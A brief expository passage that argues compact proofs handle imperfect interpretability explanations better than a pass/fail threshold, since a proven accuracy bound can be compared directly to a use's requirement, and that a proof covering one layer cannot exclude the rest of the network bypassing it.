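Compact proofs handle imperfect explanations better than a simple pass mark does, because an imperfect explanation still yields a true statement. If a use requires only 60% accuracy, a proof of at least 70% accuracy is enough, and the checker doesn't have to decide whether to excuse the missing 30 points. The checker can also ask for a proof about one layer instead of the whole network, but that proof can't rule out that the rest of the network undoes or bypasses what the layer does.
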